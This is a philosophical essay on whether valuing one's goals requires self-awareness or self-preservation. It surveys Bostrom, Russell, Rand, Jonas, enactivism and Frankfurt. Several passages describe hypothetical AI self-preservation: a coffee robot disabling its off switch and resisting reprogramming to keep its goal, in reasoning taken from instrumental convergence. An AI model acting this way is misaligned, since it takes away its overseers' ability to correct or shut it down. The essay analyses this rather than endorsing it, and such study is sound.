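# Whether Judging One's Own Goals Requires Self-Awareness and Self-Preservation

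## The question and what its terms can mean

People can judge their own goals. Someone who has spent ten years building a business may ask whether it was worth wanting and decide that it was not. Philosophers disagree about what a being needs before it can ask such a question. Some point to self-awareness, others to having a life that it can lose. Several thinkers have concluded that an artificial intelligence (AI) without these traits values nothing and so could never turn against its makers' intentions.

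That conclusion rests on two independent claims, one about what it takes to value something and one about what it takes to obstruct people. The terms people usually use to state these claims ("value", "self-awareness" and "self-preservation") each have several meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between those meanings.

A simple example helps to distinguish these meanings. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot does this well. What would it need in order to judge that fetching coffee is worth doing?

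### Four things people call value judgments

On the least demanding reading, the robot already makes such a judgment. Its program might give a score of 1 to every future in which its owner has coffee and 0 to every future in which she does not, and the robot picks whatever leads to the higher score. This ranks outcomes, and the ranking need not include the robot. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI, makes the same point with a machine that produces paperclips. The machine only has to work out facts, such as how many paperclips a given course of action would yield and which course would yield a great many. It doesn't need an opinion on whether paperclips are good.

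The robot also judges means, as when it takes the stairs because the lift often sticks. In an example from Russell's lecture slides, the same kind of reasoning leads the robot to conclude that it must disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Disabling the switch is an *instrumental goal*, which a system pursues only because it helps to achieve something else. Fetching the coffee is the *final goal*, which the system pursues for its own sake. Ranking outcomes and judging means are both *first-order evaluation*, which applies a standard the system already has.

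To judge its final goal, the robot would have to consider whether "fetch coffee" is a goal worth having, which is called *reflective evaluation*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) explains, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought a capacity of this kind is what makes someone a person. On his account, a person can want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, as when a smoker wants the wish to quit to win out over the wish to smoke.

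The robot could ask whether having its coffee goal leads to more coffee, and the answer would nearly always be yes, but that question only treats the goal as a means to itself. Arbital's paperclip machine would judge any change to its own program the same way, by estimating future paperclips, and would never ask whether the change was justified. The business owner was asking a different question, because "it produced more business" would not have answered her.

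*Caring* means having something at stake in an outcome, so that it matters to the system itself. Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, described people as identified with what they care about, so that they lose when it suffers and gain when it does well. The philosopher Todd May (2024), in *Care and vulnerability*, uses two marks of caring, namely that the object is important to the carer and that the carer feels a loss (grief, regret, anger) when something threatens it, though he allows that the sense of loss may not be strictly necessary. The coffee robot seems to have neither mark. If it spills the cup, its owner goes without coffee and the robot records a 0. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, made the same distinction when it described another of Russell's robots, which watches its owner to learn how important coffee is to her,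 not to itself.

Caring is not simply a more advanced form of reflection. *Five Theses About Caring* argues that animals can care, that to care is to value, and that caring cannot be reduced to belief, desire or emotion. If that is right, a dog can care about its owner without examining its desires. Caring is also different from being good. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) observes that drug cartels care about their operation just as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does about its own.

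Some readers will object that the robot has no goals to judge. AI researchers mostly avoid this question. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that they apply much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would act differently on learning that its actions had different effects. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions *as if* it had beliefs and goals, and treats this as only one condition for being a person. Other philosophers go further. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals quite literally, and they cite the view that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. Treating the robot as if it had goals is enough to predict where it will go when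 its owner asks for coffee.

### Three things people call self-awareness

A *self-model* is a system's representation of itself within its model of the world, whether or not the system has experience. To carry a tray through a doorway, for example, a robot needs a map of the building that includes its own position, width and battery charge. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which asks what a language model would need in order to have a character, includes among the requirements a self-model that need not be conscious but must be integrated with the rest of the system and play a privileged role there, so that the stakes count as the agent's own.

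A working self-model takes more than information about oneself. The philosopher John Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, before realizing that he was the shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped only when he believed that he himself was making it. The robot could make the same mistake. It might read on the building's network that unit 7 has a nearly flat battery, and carry on to the kitchen because nothing in its program connects unit 7 with itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers conclude from Perry's case that first-person thought is essential to explaining action, though Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have attacked that conclusion at length. The robot's problem looks like one an engineer could fix by programming the missing connection, without settling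 anything about consciousness.

*Introspection* is access to one's own internal states that does not come from watching one's own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions. The process must yield judgments about a mind rather than the world outside it, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening now or happened a moment ago. Many philosophers add conditions, such as that the access be direct or that it detect a state that already existed. Seeing in the mirror that one looks angry is not introspection. If the robot inferred from its movement logs that it was after coffee, it would know its goal only in the way a technician might. To introspect, it would have to learn its goal in a way that it could not use to learn the goals of other robots.

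*Phenomenal self-awareness* is conscious experience of oneself as a subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, its most basic form is present whenever someone feels thirsty or is in pain, whether or not they reflect on the feeling or can say "I". The robot has it only if running low on charge feels like something to the robot. Neither an accurate map nor a perfect readout of its own goal would show that it does.

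### Four things people call self-preservation

Russell wrote that a machine with a purpose has "a wish to preserve its own existence" because a dead machine cannot achieve its purpose. He added that the wish is not innate and that no human puts it there. This is *instrumental self-preservation*, which means avoiding shutdown because shutdown would interfere with some other goal. In an exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes, Russell insisted that a robot sent to fetch coffee needs only the desire to fetch it, not emotions or a survival instinct, to avoid shutdown, and that a toy mathematical model is enough to show this.

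A *survival drive* is a final goal of continuing to exist. One way to test whether the robot has one is to see if it resists shutdown after it has delivered the coffee and no further orders can come. A robot with only an instrumental interest in survival would then have no reason to resist, but a robot with a survival drive still would. The test is imperfect because a robot may keep working to make sure it has met its goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) points out that a machine with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might go on checking forever that it had really made 32. Bostrom also noted that humans usually place final value on their own survival, whereas a designer could build an artificial agent that places none on it. He disliked the word "drive" for instrumental goals because it suggests an inner urge, and we wouldn't say that people have a drive to fill out their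 tax returns, even though doing so helps them get nearly everything else they want.

*Goal preservation* means resisting changes to one's final goals, as distinct from resisting being shut down or destroyed. Suppose an engineer offers to reprogram the robot to fetch tea instead of coffee. The robot would survive but stop fetching coffee, so judged by its current goal, the change is about as bad as shutdown. In Arbital's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees the murders and objects to them now. Conversely, the robot might let its owner scrap it if an identical robot were about to take over, because the coffee would still be fetched. Bostrom considered goal preservation in a sense more fundamental than survival for software that can easily copy itself.

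*Self-maintenance* is a term from biology for the activity by which an organism keeps producing and repairing itself, and without which it ceases to exist. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines mortality as the constant possibility that self-maintenance will fail, and argues that regard for others can grow out of agents' shared vulnerability. The coffee robot recharges itself but does not make its own parts. It can also sit in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and work again once recharged, whereas a mouse dies if it stops maintaining itself.

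### Two claims about intelligence and goals

Much of the debate about AI refers to two claims that Bostrom set out in the same paper. One, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about which designs are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Arbital adds that it does not require every design to suit every goal or imply that all moralities are equally well founded.

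*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, are useful for very different final goals. The sand-counter and the coffee robot have different goals, but shutdown would stop both and electricity would help both. Bostrom made this claim for a wide range of goals and situations, not for all. Neither claim depends on the agent having experiences or a survival drive.

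### The reassuring argument

The argument from missing traits to safe machines runs as follows:

1. An AI can come into conflict with human intentions only if it values its goals.
2. Valuing a goal requires self-awareness and self-preservation.
3. AI systems have neither self-awareness nor self-preservation.
4. Therefore AI systems cannot come into conflict with human intentions.

The philosophers John Searle and Margaret Boden have each given a version of this argument. Its conclusion follows from the three premises if every word keeps the same meaning throughout. That is hard to ensure, because a trait can be necessary for one kind of value judgment but not for another.

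How much self-awareness judging requires depends on the kind of judging. The coffee robot can rank coffee above no coffee without representing itself at all. It needs a self-model once its own body affects the plan. For example, a robot that is missing from its own model of the world cannot work out that switching it off would mean no coffee. To judge its final goal, it would have to represent that goal as its own, which takes more than representing its own location, although philosophers dispute whether it also takes introspection or experience. Caring may well require experience but not reflection, if dogs care. Whether judging requires self-preservation also depends on the kind of judging. A philosopher can consistently hold that nothing is at stake for a being that does not maintain itself and that the coffee robot ranks outcomes perfectly well.

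The argument works only if both premises hold under the same meaning of "values". If the word means first-order evaluation, premise 1 is plausible enough, since a machine that doesn't steer towards anything is unlikely to work against anyone, but premise 2 looks false of the coffee robot. If it means caring, premise 2 becomes a serious philosophical position, but premise 1 becomes doubtful, because a robot that disables its off switch has defied its owner whether or not anything matters to it.

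The main positions in the debate part company at different lines:

- Philosophers who hold that only a being that can perish has values accept premise 2 as far as self-preservation goes, and mean self-maintenance by it. They can readily accept premise 3 for present-day computers. Nothing in their view commits them to premise 1.
- Those who hold that judging one's goals takes self-awareness accept premise 2 for reflective evaluation. Christine Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Kant, grants that all animals act; self-consciousness, on her account, is what lets a being count a desire as a reason instead of merely being moved by it. Premise 1 is again no part of the view.
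- Those who hold that evaluation needs neither trait deny premise 2, at least for first-order evaluation. Hilary Kornblith has argued something similar about belief: animals revise their beliefs rationally in the face of evidence without reflecting on them.
- Bostrom and Russell give grounds for denying premise 1 wherever valuing means more than pursuing. For capable systems with goals that reach into the future, they also expect the self-preservation half of premise 3 to fail, in the instrumental sense.
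- Researchers who run experiments on language models treat premise 3 as an empirical matter, which they can test separately for self-models, introspection and resistance to shutdown.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, is also reassuring, but for different reasons. He agrees that intelligence is independent of goals, and adds that an intelligent system might have no overarching goals at all, but he disputes instrumental convergence. In *What Does AI Want?* he distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self and an impulse to survive, from the programmed goals of digital systems, which are narrow, depend on context and come with neither. In the version of the HAL essay that Human Progress published, he writes that no chess engine resists a reboot just as it is about to deliver mate. He argues that designers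 should therefore make every goal conditional on further instructions, and he sees no reason why a machine built that way would resist being switched off. Boudry does not rule out conflict, however. He concedes that systems which went through many rounds of natural selection without human supervision could well resist shutdown, and he advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, because their role-play can amount to deception in practice.

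## The view that only a being that can perish has values

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that living things have something to care about because they are constantly at risk of dying. A coffee robot can be left in a cupboard for a year and lose nothing, so in his view it has no goals of its own.

### Serving a purpose and having one

Jonas made the argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) as a reply to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to make "purpose" scientifically respectable by defining it through behaviour. On their account, a thing behaves purposefully if one can interpret its behaviour as aiming at some end state. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour that works by negative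 feedback, in which the thing registers how far it is from the end state and uses that error to correct its course. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful in this sense. Although people use a gun for a purpose, the gun itself is not purposeful in this sense, because nothing in it tracks the target.

Jonas replied that the torpedo serves the navy's purpose but has none of its own. When a hungry fox turns to follow a hare, its desire for food connects what it sees to what it does. In the torpedo, only wiring connects the sensor to the rudder, so sinking the ship satisfies no desire in the torpedo.

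Jonas traced wanting back to metabolism. Unlike a torpedo, which exists even when it is lying in a warehouse, an organism must stay active to exist, because it remains the same organism only by constantly replacing its matter. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) quotes his description of organisms as things "whose existence is their own achievement". Because that achievement can fail, an organism needs to avoid perishing, a concern that no feedback loop supplies.

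Some organisms can also pause. A dried-out tardigrade, a microscopic animal, has almost no measurable metabolism and can revive years later when it gets wet. Jonas could answer that the tardigrade first had to build a body that survives drying, while the robot built nothing. But the argument would then have to rest on self-production, because the ability to pause would no longer separate machines from organisms.

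Other writers say the difference between the fox and the torpedo is that the fox has a goal, while the torpedo is assigned one. Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) contrasts a living cell, which determines itself, with a bank machine, which people determine from outside. *Living Systems* (Villalobos and Ward, 2015) treats Thompson's book as the fullest statement of this line of thought. But people get many of their goals from parents, teachers and evolution, so the trouble can't quite be where the goal came from, though this contrast makes it sound that way. A girl whose parents force her to take piano lessons, for example, may end up loving the piano.

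A better test is what the goal does for the system now. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, contrast two explanations of why the heart's function is to pump blood. The evolutionary explanation is that natural selection favoured past hearts for pumping. The explanation they prefer is that the rest of the body relies on this pumping to keep going, and the heart relies on the rest of the body. The standard for a good heart then comes from the living body, whatever its history. A thermostat's parts don't rely on the room being warm. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make the same distinction between organisms and ordinary artefacts such as hammers and engines, whose functions come from a user or designer. They add that this difference alone is not enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

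### Rand's indestructible robot

The novelist Ayn Rand reached a similar conclusion from a thought experiment about a robot that nothing can harm. The argument that Rand (1961), in *The Objectivist Ethics*, built around it goes roughly as follows:

1. A value is something that one acts to gain or keep.
2. To act in this way, one must face an alternative, so that the outcome makes a difference to oneself.
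3. The one fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it. Matter changes its form but never ceases to exist.
4. A robot that moves and acts, but that nothing can change, damage or destroy, does not face this alternative. It has nothing to gain or lose.
5. Therefore the robot has no values, and only living things can have them.

Rand concluded that each organism's own life is its ultimate value, the standard by which everything else is good or bad for it.

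The robot in this story cannot die, and nothing can affect it in any way. Rand treats these two properties as one, but her argument depends mostly on the second. In the *Iliad*, the god Ares is immortal, but when a mortal wounds him he bellows with pain and complains to Zeus. He has something to lose even though he can't lose his life. If such a being is possible, then valuing requires that things can go badly for the valuer, and death is only one way for that to happen. Rand's defenders deny that such a being is possible. Harry Binswanger, a longtime associate of hers, held that pleasure and pain themselves depend on life, in a 1977 letter published on Check Your Premises, the blog of the Ayn Rand Society. Rand likewise described pain as a warning that something threatens the body. That plausibly explains why animals evolved to feel pain, but it doesn't show that a being that cannot die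 could not feel it.

Binswanger was writing to the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *On the Randian Argument* (1971) is the best-known criticism of Rand's reasoning. According to Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a hostile summary of the article, Nozick asked why someone could not program a machine to value states of affairs that don't affect it. He also asked why the robot could not read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find it convincing and adopt its values.

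Binswanger replied with the example of a robot that gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it does so. He thought that, apart from what its designers wanted, nothing could make the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect, because neither outcome makes any difference to the robot. A heart also has two effects, pumping blood and making a thumping noise, but we can call pumping its function, partly because pumping keeps the animal alive.

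Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed another way to tell what the robot aims at. An observer can kick over a pile to see if the robot rebuilds it, then sweep away the footprints to see if it walks back to replace them. If it repairs only the piles, and finds a new route to the stones when someone blocks the old one, then its behaviour aims at piles. The observer doesn't need to know what benefits the robot. The test doesn't show that the robot cares about piles, so Binswanger could still say that nothing is at stake for it. But Rand claimed that such a robot could have no goals at all, and that looks false if "goal" is used in the sense in which the coffee robot has one.

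Nozick next objected that life need not be a value even if only living things have values. Concluding that it is requires a principle such as "whatever is necessary for having values is itself valuable". But nobody would value a cure for cancer if nobody ever got cancer, so this principle would make cancer valuable too. Restricting the principle to what is necessary for *all* values excludes cancer, but it would make mortality a value, because on Rand's own premises being mortal and destructible is necessary for all values. Jonas came close to welcoming this conclusion when he called mortality "the narrow door through which value" entered an indifferent universe. Nozick's reply would be that a condition for having values is not automatically worth valuing.

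He also asked why life should be the ultimate end rather than, for example, death or the greatest happiness of the greatest number. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Rand, in a passage that Check Your Premises quotes, gives her answer that any other ultimate end would lead to death if someone consistently pursued it. Elliot Temple, in a discussion that Conjectures and Refutations reprints, argued that someone who wanted the greatest possible amount of death would first have to reach every other solar system, which would take space travel, peace, capitalism and perhaps a million years of staying alive. Temple took this to support Rand, but it seems to undermine her view, because the death-maximizer values survival only as a means. Bostrom and Russell expect the same instrumental self-preservation from machines with no love of life. The philosopher Eric Mack made the related objection in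 1984 that a person could accept that only living things have values and still regard survival as a means to serving God or the common good.

Two more objections concern Rand's premises. Michael Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, argues that Rand begs the question against people who believe in absolute value, meaning value that isn't *for* anyone in particular. And according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, critics point out that real robots, unlike hers, break, sometimes because they did their job badly, so by her own reasoning they could have values. Anyone who wants to keep tying values to perishing therefore needs to explain why a cell's way of perishing is special.

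### How a cell could have standards of its own

Enactive researchers in cognitive science, who explain minds through what living things do to stay alive, have tried to say why only a being that can perish has values. Weber and Varela combined Jonas's philosophy with a theory of the cell that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in Chile in the early 1970s.

The theory begins with self-production, or *autopoiesis*. An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions produce and maintain the membrane, which holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

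A self-producing cell is also *precarious*, meaning that its parts decay and it falls apart unless it keeps renewing them. Weber and Varela think this is enough to give the cell the basic purpose of maintaining its own identity. They call this affirmation of one's own continued existence the "mother-value" of all values.

Once there is such a purpose, things in the environment can be good or bad by its standard. In Varela's example, sucrose becomes food when a bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of it and uses it to keep going. Nothing in the molecule's structure alone makes it food. Weber and Varela distinguish the bacterium's *environment*, which is everything that physically acts on it, from its *world*, which is the environment as it bears on the bacterium's survival. On their account, the standard by which sucrose is good for the bacterium comes from the kind of thing the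 bacterium is, so no programmer or observer has to supply it.

Weber and Varela think that organisms really have purposes. They want to overturn a view that goes back to Kant, who thought that people can't help describing organisms in terms of purposes but can never know that the purposes are really there. Many modern biologists likewise describe organisms as if they had purposes because it is convenient.

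Ezequiel Di Paolo, another leading enactivist, pointed out a gap in this argument in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). Self-production is all or nothing, because a cell is alive while its internal state lets it keep producing itself and dead otherwise. A cell might run its usual reactions while a poison slowly builds up around it. Until it dies, it meets the definition of autopoiesis as well as it ever did. Once it has died, there is no cell left for the poison to be bad for. So self-production alone cannot account for *getting worse*, being ill, or being at risk, and those are the judgments a living thing would have to make to stay alive.

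Di Paolo added *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can detect when its state is heading towards the edge of V and act to turn it back. The first cell is alive as long as its state is inside V, but nothing in it responds to whether that state is moving towards the edge or away from it. An adaptive cell swims off before its state reaches the edge. Some living states are then worse than others *for the cell*, because the cell treats them differently. Varela's bacterium already had this ability, since it swam towards sugar instead of waiting for it, so his example relied on more than self-production.

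A thermostat also detects and corrects deviations, but it isn't precarious, because it still works in a freezing room. The enactive account therefore requires both adaptivity and precariousness. Adaptivity lets a system make finer distinctions than alive or dead, and precariousness makes those distinctions matter to the system. A machine that regulated its own temperature and charge would come closer than a thermostat, but it would qualify only if its existence depended on that regulation.

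This also answers the objection about robots that break. A robot may wear out if it does its job badly, but it was not making itself. But if engineers built a machine that produced its own parts, decayed without constant work and steered away from breakdown, an enactivist would have no good reason to deny that it had standards of its own.

### The candle flame

A candle flame is also precarious. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and it goes out without oxygen. Villalobos and Ward point out that nobody says the flame values oxygen, or that it burns wax because it wants to preserve its existence, which raises the question of why we should say such things of a bacterium.

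Enactivists answer the narrow question by pointing out that a flame makes neither its wick nor its wax, and does nothing when the oxygen runs low. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise argue that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state after a disturbance, but that the norms governing their persistence have different origins. If observers could call a system an agent whenever it tended to return to some state, the word would no longer pick out anything interesting.

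Villalobos and Ward's deeper objection is that the circular organization of living systems does not justify the enactivist conclusion that such systems have a point of view. Maturana, who developed the theory of autopoiesis with Varela, accepted the same biology but drew no conclusions about purpose from it. On the approach that descends from him, living systems have no goals, and nothing is good or bad for them in any sense that would have to be added to a physical description. It is an important fact about a cell that its reactions depend on each other in a loop, but one can state that fact completely without the word "value".

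The missing step comes from Jonas, who drew it from experience rather than biology. He thought we know purpose first from our own case, as creatures who get hungry and want to go on living, and that we can recognize it in other organisms because we are organisms ourselves. He wrote that life "can only be known by life". Carl Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, notes that for Jonas the reality of purpose rests on this evidence from experience and not on scientific explanation.

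Arguing from our own experience that another creature wants to live is reasonable for a fox, which has a brain, flinches when hurt and descends from the same ancestors as people. The argument is much weaker for bacteria. Each of us knows from the inside what it's like to be a conscious animal that wants to live. It is hard to say how much of the wanting would be left without the consciousness, and our own experience can't tell us, because we have never wanted anything without being conscious.

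### Whether avoiding death is enough

Even if the enactive argument works, the kind of value it explains is rather thin. Barrett points out in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that norms, as enactivists define them, are purely negative. They count against states that threaten the system's survival but don't distinguish among states that don't threaten it, which include most of what people value. For example, learning the cello and learning Portuguese probably don't threaten a person's survival, so these norms give her no basis for choosing between them.

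Barrett asks whether precariousness can support anything more than this. Weber and Varela describe self-maintenance as self-affirmation, but the fact that something will fall apart unless it keeps working only gives it something to avoid. Someone on a tightrope has every reason not to fall, but that doesn't explain why she wanted to cross. Jonas saw this problem, observing that if lasting were all that mattered, life should never have begun, and that what counts is the "duration of what". Weber and Varela quote him and insist that they don't mean survival for survival's sake, but Barrett finds it unclear what else they mean.

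Barrett thinks adaptivity does not solve this. An adaptive system acts to get back to safety. It may come back changed, and the change may be an improvement, but the system was never aiming to improve. This makes growth and creativity look like lucky accidents. He suggests that enactivists may have to stop defining value as the stable persistence of an identity.

One reply is that living bodies have much finer standards than "stay alive". Barandiaran and Rama note that how fast each part of an organism should work depends on what the other parts are doing. For example, someone who has held their breath for two minutes needs to breathe faster, and someone who drank plenty earlier can drink less on a cool afternoon. These standards apply long before anyone is in danger of dying, but they are still about keeping the body going, so they don't help with the cello example.

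The other reply is to find something besides the body that maintains itself, and Barandiaran and Rama propose habits. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the brain connections, muscles and surroundings that make the action easy to repeat. They don't think a single habit is enough to make a subject with norms, since on its own it looks more like a parasite. But a person has thousands of habits that support or undermine one another. A cellist's practising supports her concerts, her friendships with other musicians and her way of listening to the radio. Each thing she does can help or harm her habits as a whole, just as each meal can help or harm her body.

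On this account a goal organizes such habits for a while. Barandiaran and Rama say that goal-directed behaviour has to start in relation to the goal, adjust to obstacles, and end appropriately, when the agent either recognizes success or gives up in a coherent way. They apply this to a well-known mistake that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches, but the baby reaches for A again. Although nobody's survival is at stake, the baby has gone wrong by her own standards, because her habit of reaching for A no longer serves her goal of getting the toy.

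This reply loosens the link between values and death. The thing that can perish is now a way of living, which a cellist who gives up music for good can lose while staying healthy. A machine without a metabolism might then qualify as having values. A language model whose weights stay fixed while people use it would not, because nothing it does strengthens or weakens its habits, but a robot that kept learning at work might start to develop a web of habits. Barandiaran and Rama don't go that far. They describe the web of habits as distinct from the organism's biological organization but supported by it and embedded in it. The analogy with metabolism doesn't settle whether that support has to be biological.

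### Self-sacrifice and suicide

People sometimes judge that something is worth dying for, or that their lives are not worth continuing. Both seem to be value judgments that go against survival, which makes them hard to explain with a theory that derives all value from survival.

The theory might claim that everything a being values must serve its survival, or only that a being must be able to perish in order to value anything. A mother who runs into a burning house to save her child is a counterexample to the first claim but not to the second, because she can perish.

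Rand and Binswanger are committed to something like the stronger claim, since Binswanger wrote that "to be a value is to be pro-life". Their followers have tried to reconcile this with heroism. In the discussion reprinted in Conjectures and Refutations, Justin Mallone describes a soldier who takes on a very dangerous mission because killing a tyrant matters more to him than better odds of staying alive. For Mallone this is no sacrifice, because a sacrifice means giving up a greater value for a lesser one. That use of the word may be sensible, but it implies that the soldier values something above his own survival. Binswanger insisted that Rand never meant the mere prolonging of life, and that the standard is the life proper to a rational being. If so, "life" means a certain kind of life, and some other standard is needed to identify which kind.

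Rand also held that only human beings can act to destroy themselves, while animals automatically act to further their lives. The honeybee is a problem for this view, because a worker bee that stings a mammal usually dies when her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out part of her abdomen. Enactivists can explain the bee more easily. Thompson counts an ant colony, as well as the single ant, as a self-determining unit, and a beehive presumably qualifies too. The bee's death then serves a larger system that maintains itself, though this makes it less clear whether the standard belongs to the bee or to the hive.

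A similar argument works for some human cases. According to Barrett, enactivists have proposed that one organism can contain several autonomous "selves". If habits and commitments can form an identity that maintains itself, a prisoner on hunger strike may be sacrificing his body to preserve something else that is precarious, his identity as a member of a political movement.

Suicide is harder to explain this way. Someone in unbearable pain who wants everything to stop isn't preserving any of their selves. An enactivist could insist that the act must protect some identity, but if every act counts as protecting some self, we can't learn anything from the theory about what people value. Enactivists would do better to give up the claim that valuing always protects a self. The ability to value things may have come from a struggle to stay alive, but a person may still use it to judge that the struggle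 should end.

Weakening the view in this way answers the objection from self-sacrifice, but it also removes one line of support. If survival doesn't determine what a being values, it can only explain why anything matters to the being at all. The relevant tests of that claim are Nozick's programmed machine and Ares, not brave soldiers.

### Whether the view requires self-awareness

In Rand's version of this view, a being can have values without being aware. She wrote that nourishment, water and sunlight are the values that a plant's nature sets it to seek, and she thought plants seek them without consciousness. In her account, animals also have sensation and perception, which guide them automatically, and only humans have to work out what is good for them by reasoning. Awareness is therefore something that certain organisms need in order to achieve their values.

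Weber and Varela are harder to classify. They write that life is always subjective "in the strong sense of the word" and ascribe a subjective perspective to even the simplest organisms. That sounds like phenomenal self-awareness in bacteria. But they also define subjectivity as the absolute interest an organism takes in its continued existence, and a bacterium could have such an interest without any experience, if having it just means regulating itself to survive. On either reading, the bacterium doesn't need introspection or a self-model that represents it as the one swimming towards the sugar.

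If the bacterium feels nothing, sucrose guides it as an error signal guides the torpedo, except that the bacterium's existence depends on the outcome. It then has a standard of its own, but it would be a stretch to say that it cares, at least if caring involves anything like the sense of loss Todd May describes. If the bacterium does feel something, it may well care, but then the theory needs evidence that single cells are conscious, and self-production and adaptivity don't provide it. Feeling alone may also give the bacterium something at stake, in which case a machine that could suffer would have something at stake whether or not it could die.

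On either reading, the view is about how things can matter to a being, and it offers much less on how a being could judge its own final goal. The bacterium can't ask whether staying alive is worth the trouble, but people can. Binswanger's letter held that morality begins only after someone has chosen to live, and that "one cannot say one ought to choose to live". For Rand's followers, every value depends on that choice, and there is no further standard for judging the choice itself. They can answer the business owner who asks whether her ten years were worth it, since she can consider what those years did for her life, but they have no answer for someone who asks whether life itself is worth it.

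## The view that judging one's goals takes self-awareness

Several philosophers think self-awareness explains why people can ask whether life is worth living and bacteria can't. In their view, people can judge their goals because they can step back from what they want and decide whether to go along with it. Mortality doesn't explain the difference, because both people and bacteria are mortal.

### Wanting to want

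Harry Frankfurt set out this idea in 1971 in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Gary Watson reprinted the paper in the essay collection *Free Will* (1982), along with his own criticism of it.

Frankfurt defines a *first-order desire* as a desire to do or not to do something, and a *second-order desire* as a desire to have or not to have a particular first-order desire. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor wants the craving but does not want to take the drug, and he might even make sure that he can't get any. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that actually moves one to act. Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*.

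He illustrates the difference with addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. It never does, so he feels that a force other than his own is moving him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling one, but he has no preference about which wins.

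A wanton can work out how to get the drug and wait for the right moment, but he never considers whether the desire for it is worth having. If we grant that the coffee robot has desires, it is a wanton too. It can work out how to get the coffee, but it has no view about whether its desire for coffee should determine what it does.

In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt makes reflection necessary for having any goals at all. He imagines being struck, out of nowhere, by a desire to kill his beloved son. The desire is real, and firing a pistol would satisfy it, but it horrifies him. He concludes that killing his son is not one of his goals and that he doesn't have even a weak reason to fire. In his view, a desire gives someone a goal only if they identify with it. Since other animals can't step back from their desires, they have no goals in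 this sense and can't make decisions. They can still act intelligently, as an insect does when it keeps adjusting its escape from someone trying to swat it.

This seems too strict. The example shows that a desire someone rejects doesn't give them a goal, but a fox chasing a hare hasn't rejected anything. Frankfurt's earlier paper was also less strict, since it allowed that wantons can deliberate and that some animals appear to make decisions. Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. The fox and the coffee robot have goals if a goal is whatever a system pursues for its own sake, but not if a goal has to be something the system has accepted as its own.

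Frankfurt's argument requires a system to model its own desires as well as its position and battery charge, and to have preferences about those desires. It doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. In the 1971 paper, desires can be unconscious and people can be wrong about what they want. In the lectures, Frankfurt adds that people may form their higher-order responses "on the run and without full awareness". He describes the underlying ability as dividing one's consciousness and watching part of it from a distance, which sounds like introspection of conscious experience, but he is describing how humans do it and doesn't argue that it is the only way.

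### Judging some desires to be better than others

The philosopher Charles Taylor agreed that people evaluate their desires, but he thought they do so in two very different ways. In a 1976 essay that Watson also reprinted, he describes someone who is hungry but puts off lunch so that she can swim first. She evaluates her desires only to fit them together. Taylor calls such a person a *simple weigher*. For her, wanting something is enough to make it good, and she gives up a desire only when it happens to get in the way of something she wants more.

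A *strong evaluator* also judges desires as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. Suppose a soldier is tempted to run away. He might stay because running is cowardly, even if running wouldn't prevent him from getting anything else he wants. No change in circumstances would let him give in to his fear and still be brave, because courage partly consists in not giving in to fear.

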